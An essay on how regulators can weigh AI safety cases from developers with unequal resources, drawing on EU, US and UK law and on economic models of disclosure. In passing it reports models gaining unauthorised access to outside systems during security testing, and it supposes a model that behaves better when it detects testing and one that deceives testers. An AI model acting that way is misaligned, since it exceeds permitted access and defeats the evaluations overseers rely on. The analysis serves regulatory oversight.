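# How regulators should weigh safety cases from AI developers with unequal resources

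## What a safety case is and who has to judge it

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and military equipment for decades. Since about 2024, AI companies and governments have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The company that built the system normally writes the case, and a regulator may then have to decide whether to believe it. That decision is difficult because the company wants its case accepted, usually knows its system much better than the regulator does, and may have a hundred times the budget of another company submitting a case.

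### Claim, argument and evidence

Many writers on AI start from the definition of a safety case in Defence Standard 00-56, from Britain's Ministry of Defence. Under that standard, a safety case has to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given application in a given environment. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, quotes the definition in full in *Safety cases at AISI*.

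A safety case has three main parts: a claim, an argument and evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a large model that anyone with a free online account can use. The claim is that the model, offered this way, has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such a disaster even if it tried. To make this checkable, the developer sets a red line for each dangerous ability and argues that the model crosses none of them. The evidence consists of test results with the scripts that produced them, a report from outsiders who tried to provoke dangerous behaviour, a record of the experts who chose the red lines, and a forecast of how far better tools and prompting could raise the model's abilities after release. The case allows for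 about a year of such improvements. Once the model improves beyond that, the case expires and the developer must write a new one.

Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness, but it shows what a reviewer has to examine. No practical test can measure a yearly risk of one in ten million. The tests show that the model failed certain tasks. The argument infers the risk from those results by assuming that the experts put the red lines in the right places and left none out, so the claim could be false even if every result in the file is accurate.

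A safety case concerns one system and starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, so the case fails unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Test results alone are not a safety case, and neither is a list of good practices that the developer followed. A safety case also differs from a safety framework, the company-wide policy in which a developer sets out how it will assess and limit the risks of all its models. A framework might commit the company to extra safeguards once a model passes some threshold, whereas a safety case has to justify that threshold as well as show that the company respected it.

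### From oil platforms to language models

Safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with rulebooks. According to Buhl and colleagues, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to demonstrate that a system was safe by showing that its design followed specific rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, since a company could comply with every rule without asking what might go wrong with the installation as a whole. In Britain's offshore oil industry, the decisive accident was the 1988 explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator. The practice spread to defence and aerospace, and later to software and self-driving cars.

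Developers brought safety cases into AI through their own policies. By 2024 Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its plans for more dangerous models, and Google DeepMind had made a safety case one of its levels of protection. AISI began sketching cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, but said nobody could yet write a full one because the methods for controlling such models rested on open research questions, and researchers disagreed widely about which methods would work. It isn't clear that anyone can write one now. According to Lynch and Corbett's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in November 2026 that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called itself highly uncertain.

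Even in the older industries where safety cases are widespread, it is unclear how well they work. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they improve safety, partly because the accidents they are meant to prevent are rare, which makes such evidence hard to produce. Most practitioners think safety cases work. Critics reply that an adequate case is very hard to write and to review, so the document can give everyone a false sense of assurance. This criticism matters most to regulators because it applies to reviewing a case as much as to writing one.

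### The regulator's problem

The developer decides which tests to run, which results to include and how to describe them, and it gains if the regulator approves. Even a sincere team that has spent a year on a model will tend to look for evidence that lets it ship. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, has said that some companies are under competitive pressure and that there is a clear danger of their releasing products they have not tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She also thought the industry's warnings that AI could wipe out humanity might be marketing. A regulator in her position has to discount both companies' assurances that their products are safe and their warnings that AI is dangerous.

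A regulator can make two kinds of error. A false approval lets an unsafe system through, and the public bears the harm. A false refusal stops a safe system, so people lose its benefits and the developer loses its investment, which may put a small firm out of business. If the regulator requires more confidence before approving, but the evidence stays the same, it will stop more unsafe systems and also more safe ones. Only better evidence, or a better reading of the same evidence, can reduce both errors.

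Suppose a large developer, L, and a small one, S, have equally safe models. L has 300 people working on safety and can pay for months of testing and for outside experts. S has eight people working on safety and can pay for one outside test. L submits 600 pages and the results of 40 tests, while S submits 50 pages and the results of five. A regulator that treats a longer submission as evidence of a safer model will favour L for having more money.

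There is a second gap, between each developer and the regulator, and it makes L's case harder to judge than S's. If the regulator has the staff to check ten tests closely, it can check everything S sent but only a quarter of what L sent. L's evidence is richer, but the regulator has to take the rest of it on trust, and L's specialists know more than the regulator's about the part it does check. So the regulator could easily make the mistake of refusing S because it sent little evidence, and of approving L because it sent too much to examine.

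The second gap exists in Brussels. Before the EU's enforcement powers began, 40 of the 140 staff of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Those 40 have to cover every provider of advanced models on the European market. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the policy group Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

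### Who can demand evidence in late 2026

The EU, Britain and the three US states with frontier AI laws do not require a full safety case for an AI model. The EU comes closest, and it is the only one of them with a general legal power to take a frontier model off the market on safety grounds.

| Regime | What developers must provide | Who can check it | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
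| EU | A safety framework and a Model Report from signatories of the Code of Practice; other proof of compliance from the rest | The AI Office and experts whom the Commission appoints | Yes, but release does not wait for approval |
| California and New York | A safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports | State authorities | Not among the laws' main provisions |
| Illinois | Much the same, mostly from 2028 | State authorities and a yearly independent auditor | Not among the law's main provisions |
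| Britain | No safety case or equivalent by law | AISI, if the developer agrees | No |

#### The European Union

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025. Those whose models may pose systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm, must assess and reduce that risk. Most of them have signed a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they do this. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Framework for the company and a Model Report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. The Model Report is the nearest thing to a safety case in any of these regimes. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here,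 and Meta signed nothing. Companies that don't sign the Code must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can request a provider's documents and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so a provider that sends only true results can still be fined if it leaves out ones the Commission asked for. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model, including its source code.

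The last step is Article 93, under which the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". It may also request measures to reduce a risk, but only where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk. This departs from the safety-case tradition, in which a nuclear operator, for example, has to resolve the inspector's doubts. If a Model Report leaves the AI Office in doubt, the provider can expect more questions, but the Office has to substantiate a serious concern before the Commission can request mitigation on that ground. Fines under Article 101 run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

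The European Commission describes technical dialogue with providers as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Within weeks it used the mildest of those powers, the request for information. In July OpenAI had acknowledged that during security testing its models had broken into a platform that programmers use, and Anthropic had acknowledged that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 1 September the Commission announced that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, which it did not name, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

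Sources differ on the day the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in such matters, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal note on Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right for the whole batch because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had been sent them.

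The legal note describes two sets of questions. One covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other covered copyright and went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogue. Such a request is a preliminary step and does not imply a finding against anyone. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on what providers tell it. The Commission can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, which had recently held its first meeting, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

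#### The American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains its approach. The state trusts the companies, which hold most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies then verify their claims. New York followed with its RAISE Act in December 2025 and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws apply only to developers of the very largest models. They all require safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

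Illinois went further on verification. Every year, large developers there must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier safety and no financial conflict of interest, and send the findings to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The penalties are modest for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audits and most other duties don't begin until January 2028. A ban on material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk takes effect a year earlier, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

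These documents overlap with a safety case but don't amount to one. Large developers in Illinois must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and those summaries provide part of the evidence a safety case needs. But the auditor examines whether the company complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work. A developer could pass the compliance part of the audit by faithfully following a lax framework, whereas in a safety case it would also have to defend the framework.

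The US federal government has set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models by executive order, but it also has other powers. In July 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*, pointed to recent US restrictions on some AI models as a risk for allies that depend on those models.

#### Britain

Britain's AISI is perhaps the best-known government tester of AI, but developers work with it voluntarily because no law obliges them to. British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block the release of one they consider unacceptably risky, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* in September 2026.

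Two months later the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade published *Guardrails for Growth*, which identifies ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards. The Society for Computers & Law lists them in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Four concern evidence: Britain has no statutory power of access to models, no independent verification of developers' safety claims, no compulsory and independently scrutinised safety assessment before high-risk systems go into use, and no compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses. The committee also found that the state has no power to halt unsafe development or deployment, too little control over training and internal use, and too few safeguards for models whose release nobody can reverse. It found the arrangements for liability and whistleblower protection inadequate.

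Britain has also not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much, and this is the weakness that most affects comparisons between developers. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. If L promises a one-in-ten-million risk and S promises one in a million, the more dangerous model may have the better-argued safety case, and there is no official standard for judging whether either promise is good enough. The committee wants ministers to set the limits, AISI to supply the technical evidence and a new regulator to enforce the limits, with powers to require independent verification, pause risky training and prohibit deployment.

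IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported that on 30 November Burnham told MPs he wanted other countries to agree that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage their risks. He also offered companies AISI's help in evaluating their models, though they can decline it.

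## What a regulator can learn from evidence supplied by an interested party

Most of what a regulator reads about a frontier model comes from the company that wants to release it. Economists have studied this kind of communication since the early 1980s. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of their theoretical work into models in which the interested party can withhold information but cannot lie, and models in which it can say whatever it likes.

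A safety case mixes verifiable evidence with unsupported assertions. "The model solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks" is verifiable if the developer supplies the tasks and access to the model, because the regulator can rerun the tasks and expose a false score. "We take safety more seriously than our competitors do" is an unsupported assertion, which any developer can easily make and the regulator cannot check. Economists call such statements cheap talk. The developer has the same motive for making both statements, but the regulator should give much more weight to the one it can check.

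### Evidence the developer cannot fake

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the logic of verifiable evidence with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may keep quiet, but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples later and hold the seller to the label. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume that the box is empty.

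Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. He noted that the model also fits a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator.

Suppose that AI models come in five equally common grades of safety, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and that every developer can prove its model's grade for free. The higher the regulator believes the grade to be, the more freely it lets the developer sell the model. If every developer kept quiet, the regulator could only assume the average grade, 3. The developer of a grade 5 model would gain by proving its grade, so it does. The regulator then assumes an average of 2.5 for the remaining models, so the developer of a grade 4 model proves its grade too, and so on down the scale.

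| Grades still silent | Average grade among them | Best developer still silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | Grade 5 gains by disclosing |
| 1 to 4 | 2.5 | Grade 4 gains by disclosing |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | Grade 3 gains by disclosing |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | Grade 2 gains by disclosing |
| 1 | 1 | Grade 1 gains nothing either way |

The developers and the regulator can work through these rounds in advance, so developers with grades 2 to 5 disclose at once, and the regulator treats silence as grade 1. The result doesn't depend on competition. Grossman proved it for a monopolist whose customers had never dealt with the firm before and never would again. That is useful for AI, where a regulator may be looking at the first model of its kind.

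The argument requires the regulator to be suspicious of silence. If the regulator gave every silent developer the average grade of 3, the developers of grade 1 and 2 models would stay silent and benefit. The law also has to let the regulator act on its suspicion. In the EU, the Commission needs a serious concern before it can request measures to reduce a risk, and a gap in a Model Report probably doesn't amount to one. But the gap can lead the AI Office to evaluate the model, so developers that want to avoid an evaluation still have some reason to fill the gap.

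Grossman distinguished laws against lying from laws that compel disclosure. In his model, a ban on lying is enough because sellers then disclose everything voluntarily. If that held for AI, regulators could punish false statements and let developers decide what to submit. But his result depends on several assumptions that fit frontier AI poorly.

### Where AI strains the assumptions

One assumption is that the seller can easily prove the truth. Grossman gave the example of a doctor who might have to put a patient through four years of medical school to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers. The doctor could instead claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but the patient could not check that. AI developers have this problem and also have trade secrets to protect. To prove that a model never saw instructions for making a pathogen, a developer might have to hand over its training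 data. If it declines, it may be hiding something from the regulator or only from its competitors. Once the regulator accepts secrecy as a good reason for silence, developers with bad results can use it too. The regulator can weaken that excuse by offering to inspect the material in confidence, on the developer's premises if necessary, and should be more suspicious of a developer that refuses this offer.

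The seller also has to know what is in the box, whereas an AI developer may be silent because it never ran the test.

The buyer also has to know when the seller is holding something back. Milgrom states that his buyer can verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know." This may be the hardest condition to meet in AI, because a company can run the same test with dozens of prompts, tools and scoring methods, and an outsider sees only the runs in the file. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, found a common theme in earlier models of this situation: full disclosure breaks down when outsiders don't know how much evidence exists and the party holding it cannot prove that it has no more.

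Jiang's example is a new hedge fund that trades with its own money before it approaches investors. The investors don't know when trading began, so the manager can cut a bad start from the record and show only recent returns. The investors know this and discount what they see, but they can never be sure that the record is complete. Jiang also found that the manager sometimes leaves early losses in the record, and that investors then end up with the same opinion of the fund as if those losses had been cut. So a few bad results in a safety case do not prove that the developer has included all of its bad results.

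Even a regulator that knows how many tests exist may not have time to examine them all. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of a salesman's data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable items. Suppose that Developer L has run 40 tests, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a safer model. The regulator can check only ten, so L submits its ten best, which average about 87. If the regulator knows about the other 30, it can infer that they all scored below 75, roughly the lowest score submitted. If it also knows that such scores tend to spread evenly, it can correctly estimate that the other 30 average about 37 and all 40 average about 50. A regulator that thinks L ran only ten tests will take 87 as the average of all L's tests. Regulators should therefore find out how many tests a developer ran before reading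 the results.

A developer that reports every result can still influence the regulator's decision through its choice of tests. *Bayesian Persuasion*, by Kamenica and Gentzkow, describes a prosecutor who must by law report an investigation in full. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and initially believes the defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty. Out of 100 such defendants, the prosecutor can choose a method of investigation that incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result then raises the judge's estimate of guilt to 50%, which is just enough to convict. The prosecutor wins 60 convictions when only 30 defendants are guilty, without lying or leaving anything out. A developer could do the same with a test that every safe model and many unsafe ones pass. Seeing all the results protects the regulator only if it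 also understands how often an unsafe model would pass.

### Whether rivals will fill the gaps

If one developer leaves something out, a competitor might point it out. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that the value of such competition depends on the decision-maker. A regulator that reasons strategically and knows both the relevant variables and what the developer wants may not need a competing source. If the regulator is unsophisticated or badly informed, competition is generally not enough to bring out all the relevant verifiable information.

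Suppose the regulator knows that a model might help with cyberattacks and that Developer L wants approval. If L's safety case contains no results on cyberattacks, the regulator notices and can assume the worst. Now suppose that L's model can also tell a test from real use and behaves better in tests, and that the regulator has never heard of this problem. The regulator won't notice the omission, so L loses nothing by leaving the problem out. A safety case from Developer S doesn't help if S's model does the same thing. Both companies would face harder tests once the regulator found out, so both have a reason not to mention it.

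Competition works better when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Milgrom and Roberts found that it can then reduce or even remove the regulator's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. The same is true when the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' welfare, but a safety regulator mainly protects other people. L and S compete for market share, but both have an interest in playing down a risk that their models share, so the regulator may have to look outside the industry for a party with opposing interests.

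Knowing the relevant variables is the condition a regulator of frontier AI can least take for granted, because new models bring risks that nobody has thought to ask about. If a regulator had asked OpenAI only how its models would behave after release, it would not have learned that they broke into the programmers' platform during security testing. The regulator can infer nothing from a developer's silence about such a risk, because a developer with good results would also have had no reason to submit them.

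### Statements that cost nothing to make

Unsupported assertions need a different model, and the standard one is from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In it, a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Sending the message does not itself change the sender's payoff, and the receiver cannot check it.

In the usual textbook example, adapted here to AI, a model's safety is a number m that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the developer knows m. After hearing from the developer, the regulator chooses y, the amount of freedom to give the model. The regulator wants y to equal m, so its loss is (y − m)². The developer wants slightly more freedom than the model's safety warrants, so its loss is (y − m − b)², where b is its bias. Both sides know b.

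Let b be 0.05, so that a developer whose model has a safety of 0.50 wants a y of 0.55. The regulator can't correct for this by subtracting 0.05 from the developer's figure, because a developer that expects the subtraction will say 0.60 and get the 0.55 it wants. If the regulator subtracts 0.10, the developer will say 0.65. Each correction leads the developer to raise its figure, and it never has to stop because it loses nothing by reporting a higher number. Subtraction works for a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy because the scale doesn't change its reading in response. The regulator could decode inflated reports in a similar way if the developer lost something by exaggerating.

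Vaguer messages can still carry information. Crawford and Sobel showed that, in equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was right. With a bias of 0.05, the most informative equilibrium has three messages, which we can call "low", "medium" and "high". "Low" covers safety from 0 to 0.133, "medium" from 0.133 to 0.467 and "high" from 0.467 to 1. The regulator responds to each with the midpoint of its interval: 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733.

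For example, a developer whose model has a safety of 0.40 would like a y of 0.45. If it says "medium", it gets 0.300, which is 0.15 too low. If it says "high", it gets 0.733, which is about 0.28 too high. The developer would exaggerate a little if it could, but it truthfully says "medium" because "high" would put y further from 0.45.

The boundaries fall where the developer is indifferent between two neighbouring messages. At 0.467, for example, it wants 0.517, which is halfway between 0.300 and 0.733. Each interval must therefore be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.2 here. If the first interval has length x, the three lengths are x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4, and they add up to 1 when x is 0.133. Adding a fourth interval, of length x + 0.6, would make x negative, so the developer can credibly use at most three.

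The same calculation gives the results for other biases. The last column compares the regulator's expected loss with the loss it would expect if it heard nothing.

| Bias | Most messages possible | Where the intervals divide | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 92% lower |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 81% lower |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% lower |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | Nowhere | No lower |

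A developer with a small bias can therefore tell the regulator a good deal without any proof, while one with a bias of 0.25 or more can tell it nothing. This is the most the regulator can learn, since there is always an equilibrium in which it ignores the developer and the developer has no reason to say anything useful.

The intervals get wider towards the top of the scale because the developer's bias is upward. With a bias of 0.05, "high" covers more than half of all possible models, while "low" covers about an eighth. So a developer that admits a serious weakness gives the regulator much more precise information than one that says its model is very safe.

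The example also assumes, generously, that developers don't want much more freedom than their models' safety warrants. That could be true of a company that fears lawsuits or damage to its reputation after an accident. But a company that wants approval no matter how unsafe its model is will say whatever gets approval, so the regulator learns nothing from its statement.

*Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) models a sender that must pay for information and a receiver that cannot observe what the sender investigates. The sender discloses everything it learns, because it would not have paid to learn something it planned to hide. This gives a regulator only limited reassurance, since a developer can avoid bad news by studying its model in less detail.

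### Sorting the statements in a safety case

A regulator can use both models by sorting each statement in a safety case as checkable, checkable only with extra work, or uncheckable. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues contains all three. The test results are checkable because the scripts that produced them come with the file. The claim that the tests cover every dangerous ability that matters is checkable only with extra work, since outside experts would have to look for gaps. The forecast of how much the AI model will improve over the next year is uncheckable when the regulator has to decide.

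| Class | Example | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable | "The model solved 12 of the 100 attached tasks." | Rerun the test. If the developer could easily have supplied such a result and didn't, assume that it was bad. |
| Checkable at a cost | "These are all the tests we ran." | Compare it with computing logs and staff interviews, or check a random sample. Until then, treat it as an assertion. |
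| Uncheckable | "Our engineers foresee no other serious risk." | Give reassurance little or no weight, and take admissions of weakness seriously. |

Whether a statement is checkable depends on the regulator's powers and staff as well as on the statement itself. The AI Office can ask for access to a model's source code, while Britain's AISI needs the developer's consent, so the AI Office may be able to check a statement that AISI cannot. A regulator's staff may also have time to check all of S's results but not all of L's.

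The regulator doesn't have to check everything in the middle class, provided the developer can't predict what it will check. Suppose L has falsified four of its 40 results, and the regulator picks ten at random after L has submitted them all. The chance that it picks at least one of the four is about 70%. If the penalty for a false result is heavy, that may be enough to deter L from falsifying any of the 40. Sampling won't reveal tests that L left out, which is another reason to establish the full list first.

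A regulator can sometimes make a statement it cannot check more useful by attaching consequences to it. Grossman showed that a seller who cannot prove quality can convey it through a warranty against some visible failure. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss does not need to explain every past case. Similarly, a developer that forecasts slow improvement could agree that its approval lapses if the model exceeds a stated score.

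A promise to pay for harm is harder to interpret. Grossman's seller can always pay, but an AI catastrophe could cost far more than any developer owns. L can also afford a bigger guarantee than S even if their models are equally safe, so S may offer no guarantee only because it is short of money.

### Getting what developers would rather keep

Sorting only helps with statements a developer has already made. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, asked how a regulator can obtain information that firms don't want to give. They treated the problem as a game between an agency and an industry, and illustrated it mostly with American cases from environmental, drug and tobacco regulation. The cases show that the strategies they describe can work, but not how often.

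Firms in an industry often gain from keeping quiet together. In one example, two firms get 10 each if both stay silent and 6 each if both talk. If only one talks, it gets 8 and the silent one gets 0. As long as each trusts the other to stay silent, neither has a reason to talk. But suppose one firm would get 11 by talking alone, perhaps because new rules would hurt its rival more. That firm will then talk whatever the other does, and the other, expecting this, will talk too.

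The regulator's best source is therefore the firm with the least to lose from regulation. In the 1970s the makers of aerosol sprays tried to stay united against a ban on CFCs, the propellants that damage the ozone layer. Then S.C. Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using them. It had developed water-based propellants 20 years earlier and used CFCs in only a small fraction of its products, so a ban would cost it little. The government learned from the announcement that a ban was feasible.

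An AI regulator could look for a developer that already uses a safeguard its rivals call impractical, but it should keep that developer's motive in mind. A large developer might gladly explain the dangers of releasing a model without six months of testing if it can afford that testing and a smaller rival can't. Its account of the danger may be true and still be a poor guide to what the rule should be.

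Regulators can also demand information, but Coglianese and colleagues saw two problems that apply to AI. The agency must already know enough to ask the right question, and it is very hard to prove that an answer is incomplete. When the US Environmental Protection Agency waived penalties for companies that had failed to report studies of toxic substances, the companies handed over 11,000 studies. Some said the reporting rules had been unclear. Requiring information before approval has similar weaknesses. When the drug company Eli Lilly applied to sell Oraflex, it failed to disclose overseas deaths linked to the drug. Oraflex reportedly caused about 50 deaths in the United States before the company withdrew it.

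For this reason they advised regulators to look for willing sources first if there is time. A willing source answers follow-up questions and explains the background, while a firm facing a formal demand tends to answer only what the agency asked. They would start with compulsion when the problem is urgent, a willing source is unlikely to exist, or the agency wants to confirm something it already knows. The European Commission's preference for technical dialogue before using formal powers fits this advice.

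Regulators also learn more by dealing with the same firms repeatedly, because a firm that sometimes volunteers information against its own interests becomes more believable when it later says something that suits it. This is consistent with Jiang's warning about bad results in a disclosed record, because Jiang's fund manager loses nothing by including them. A regulator should give credit for candour when the admission harms the developer, for example by delaying a release.

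Employees may give a regulator information that their company withholds. In the 1990s David Kessler, the head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wanted to know whether tobacco companies were adding nicotine to cigarettes. His laboratories ran hundreds of tests and found nothing useful. Industry informants were much more valuable, and many needed little more than a promise of confidentiality and an appeal to civic duty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and forbids nuclear operators to punish staff who report violations to it. It also bars operators from settling employment disputes with agreements that stop people from talking to the commission.

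The FDA also found evidence in the tobacco companies' patent applications, where they had boasted of their methods for controlling nicotine. AI developers have good reason to tell customers and investors how capable their models are. If L's safety case rests on the claim that its model programs poorly, the regulator should check that claim against L's advertisements.

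## Deciding what large and small developers must submit

Regulators can best stop a developer from leaving out bad results by specifying what its safety case must contain before the developer writes it. The EU's list is in the Code of Practice's chapter on safety and security, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter.

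### What goes into a Model Report

A Model Report describes the model, the risks the developer looked for, the safeguards it added, and its reasons for going ahead. Four of the required items make selective reporting harder: complete results, random samples, the conditions under which the justification would fail, and the resources testers had.

The developer must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. It must also explain how it ran and scored each test, how it tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and how the scores compare across versions of the model. If Developer L has run 40 relevant tests, it can't submit only its ten best. But L first decides which tests are relevant, and its staff might not count a trial run abandoned halfway. The full list of tests should therefore give a reason for each one that L left out.

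Developers must submit at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs with each relevant evaluation. The samples help a reviewer see whether a model scored only 12 out of 100 because the tasks were too hard, because it refused to try, or because the testing software crashed. Five samples will usually expose a fault that affects most runs, but they will probably miss rare behaviour. If a model tries to deceive its testers in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one example is about 10% with five samples, 64% with 50 and 98% with 200. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it would be wise to choose the runs itself.

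The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. These conditions are only useful if someone can tell when they have been met. For example, "if the model solves more than 30 of the 100 attached hacking tasks" is clear, whereas "if the model's abilities increase significantly" is open to dispute.

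Finally, the report must describe the access, time, computing power and staff that the developer gave its own testers and any external evaluators. Without this information, a regulator can't tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or its testers had too little time to find it. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. External evaluators can send their part of this information directly to the AI Office. Some developers already publish a little of it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Anthropic stated that its external evaluators used settings that prevented the storage of their test content.

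### What smaller firms may leave out

The chapter includes concessions for small and medium-sized enterprises and for the somewhat larger firms that the EU calls small mid-caps. Suppose Developer S qualifies for them and Developer L doesn't.

| Duty | Developer L | Developer S |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report | Full detail | Less detail, to the extent that its size and capacity make this necessary |
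| Overseeing risk management | A board committee or an independent body | One board member may have the main responsibility |
| Supporting and monitoring it | An executive who does not also run research or products | An executive, with no stated ban on running research or products |
| Checking that it works | An internal audit function or equivalent, with outside help as appropriate | Periodic review by the board |
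| External evaluation | L finds the evaluators and gives them what they need | The same, but S may ask the AI Office for support or resources |

The governance rows describe one way to comply. The chapter presumes that it is sufficient, but a firm can choose another. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these duties in light of proportionality and the principle that a legal rule should achieve its purpose, and includes a checklist for dividing the responsibilities.

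S is not exempt from the risk assessment itself. Like L, it must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and people losing control of the model. Its tests must be at least state of the art, and it may not release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

The permission to give less detail is the easiest concession to abuse, because the chapter doesn't specify which details firms can leave out. A sensible reading would let S shorten its descriptions of the model and its procedures but not omit results, samples or failure conditions. The chapter supports this reading because it requires firms to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

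For now, few small firms need these concessions. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, but the safety chapter concerns only those with the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only five to 15 providers. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raised the threshold, many more small firms would then have to comply.

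### The "similarly safe or safer" route

A developer can skip part of the work by showing that its new model is no more dangerous than an older one, which the Safety and Security chapter calls a safe reference model. The reference model must have completed the full risk assessment, or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. For each risk, the new model then has to pass three tests:

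- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on simple benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question. The developer may ignore a negligible margin of error and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the new model more dangerous.

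If a model passes, its developer doesn't need an external evaluation of that risk before release and doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to the model afterwards. The developer still has to justify the comparison in its Model Report.

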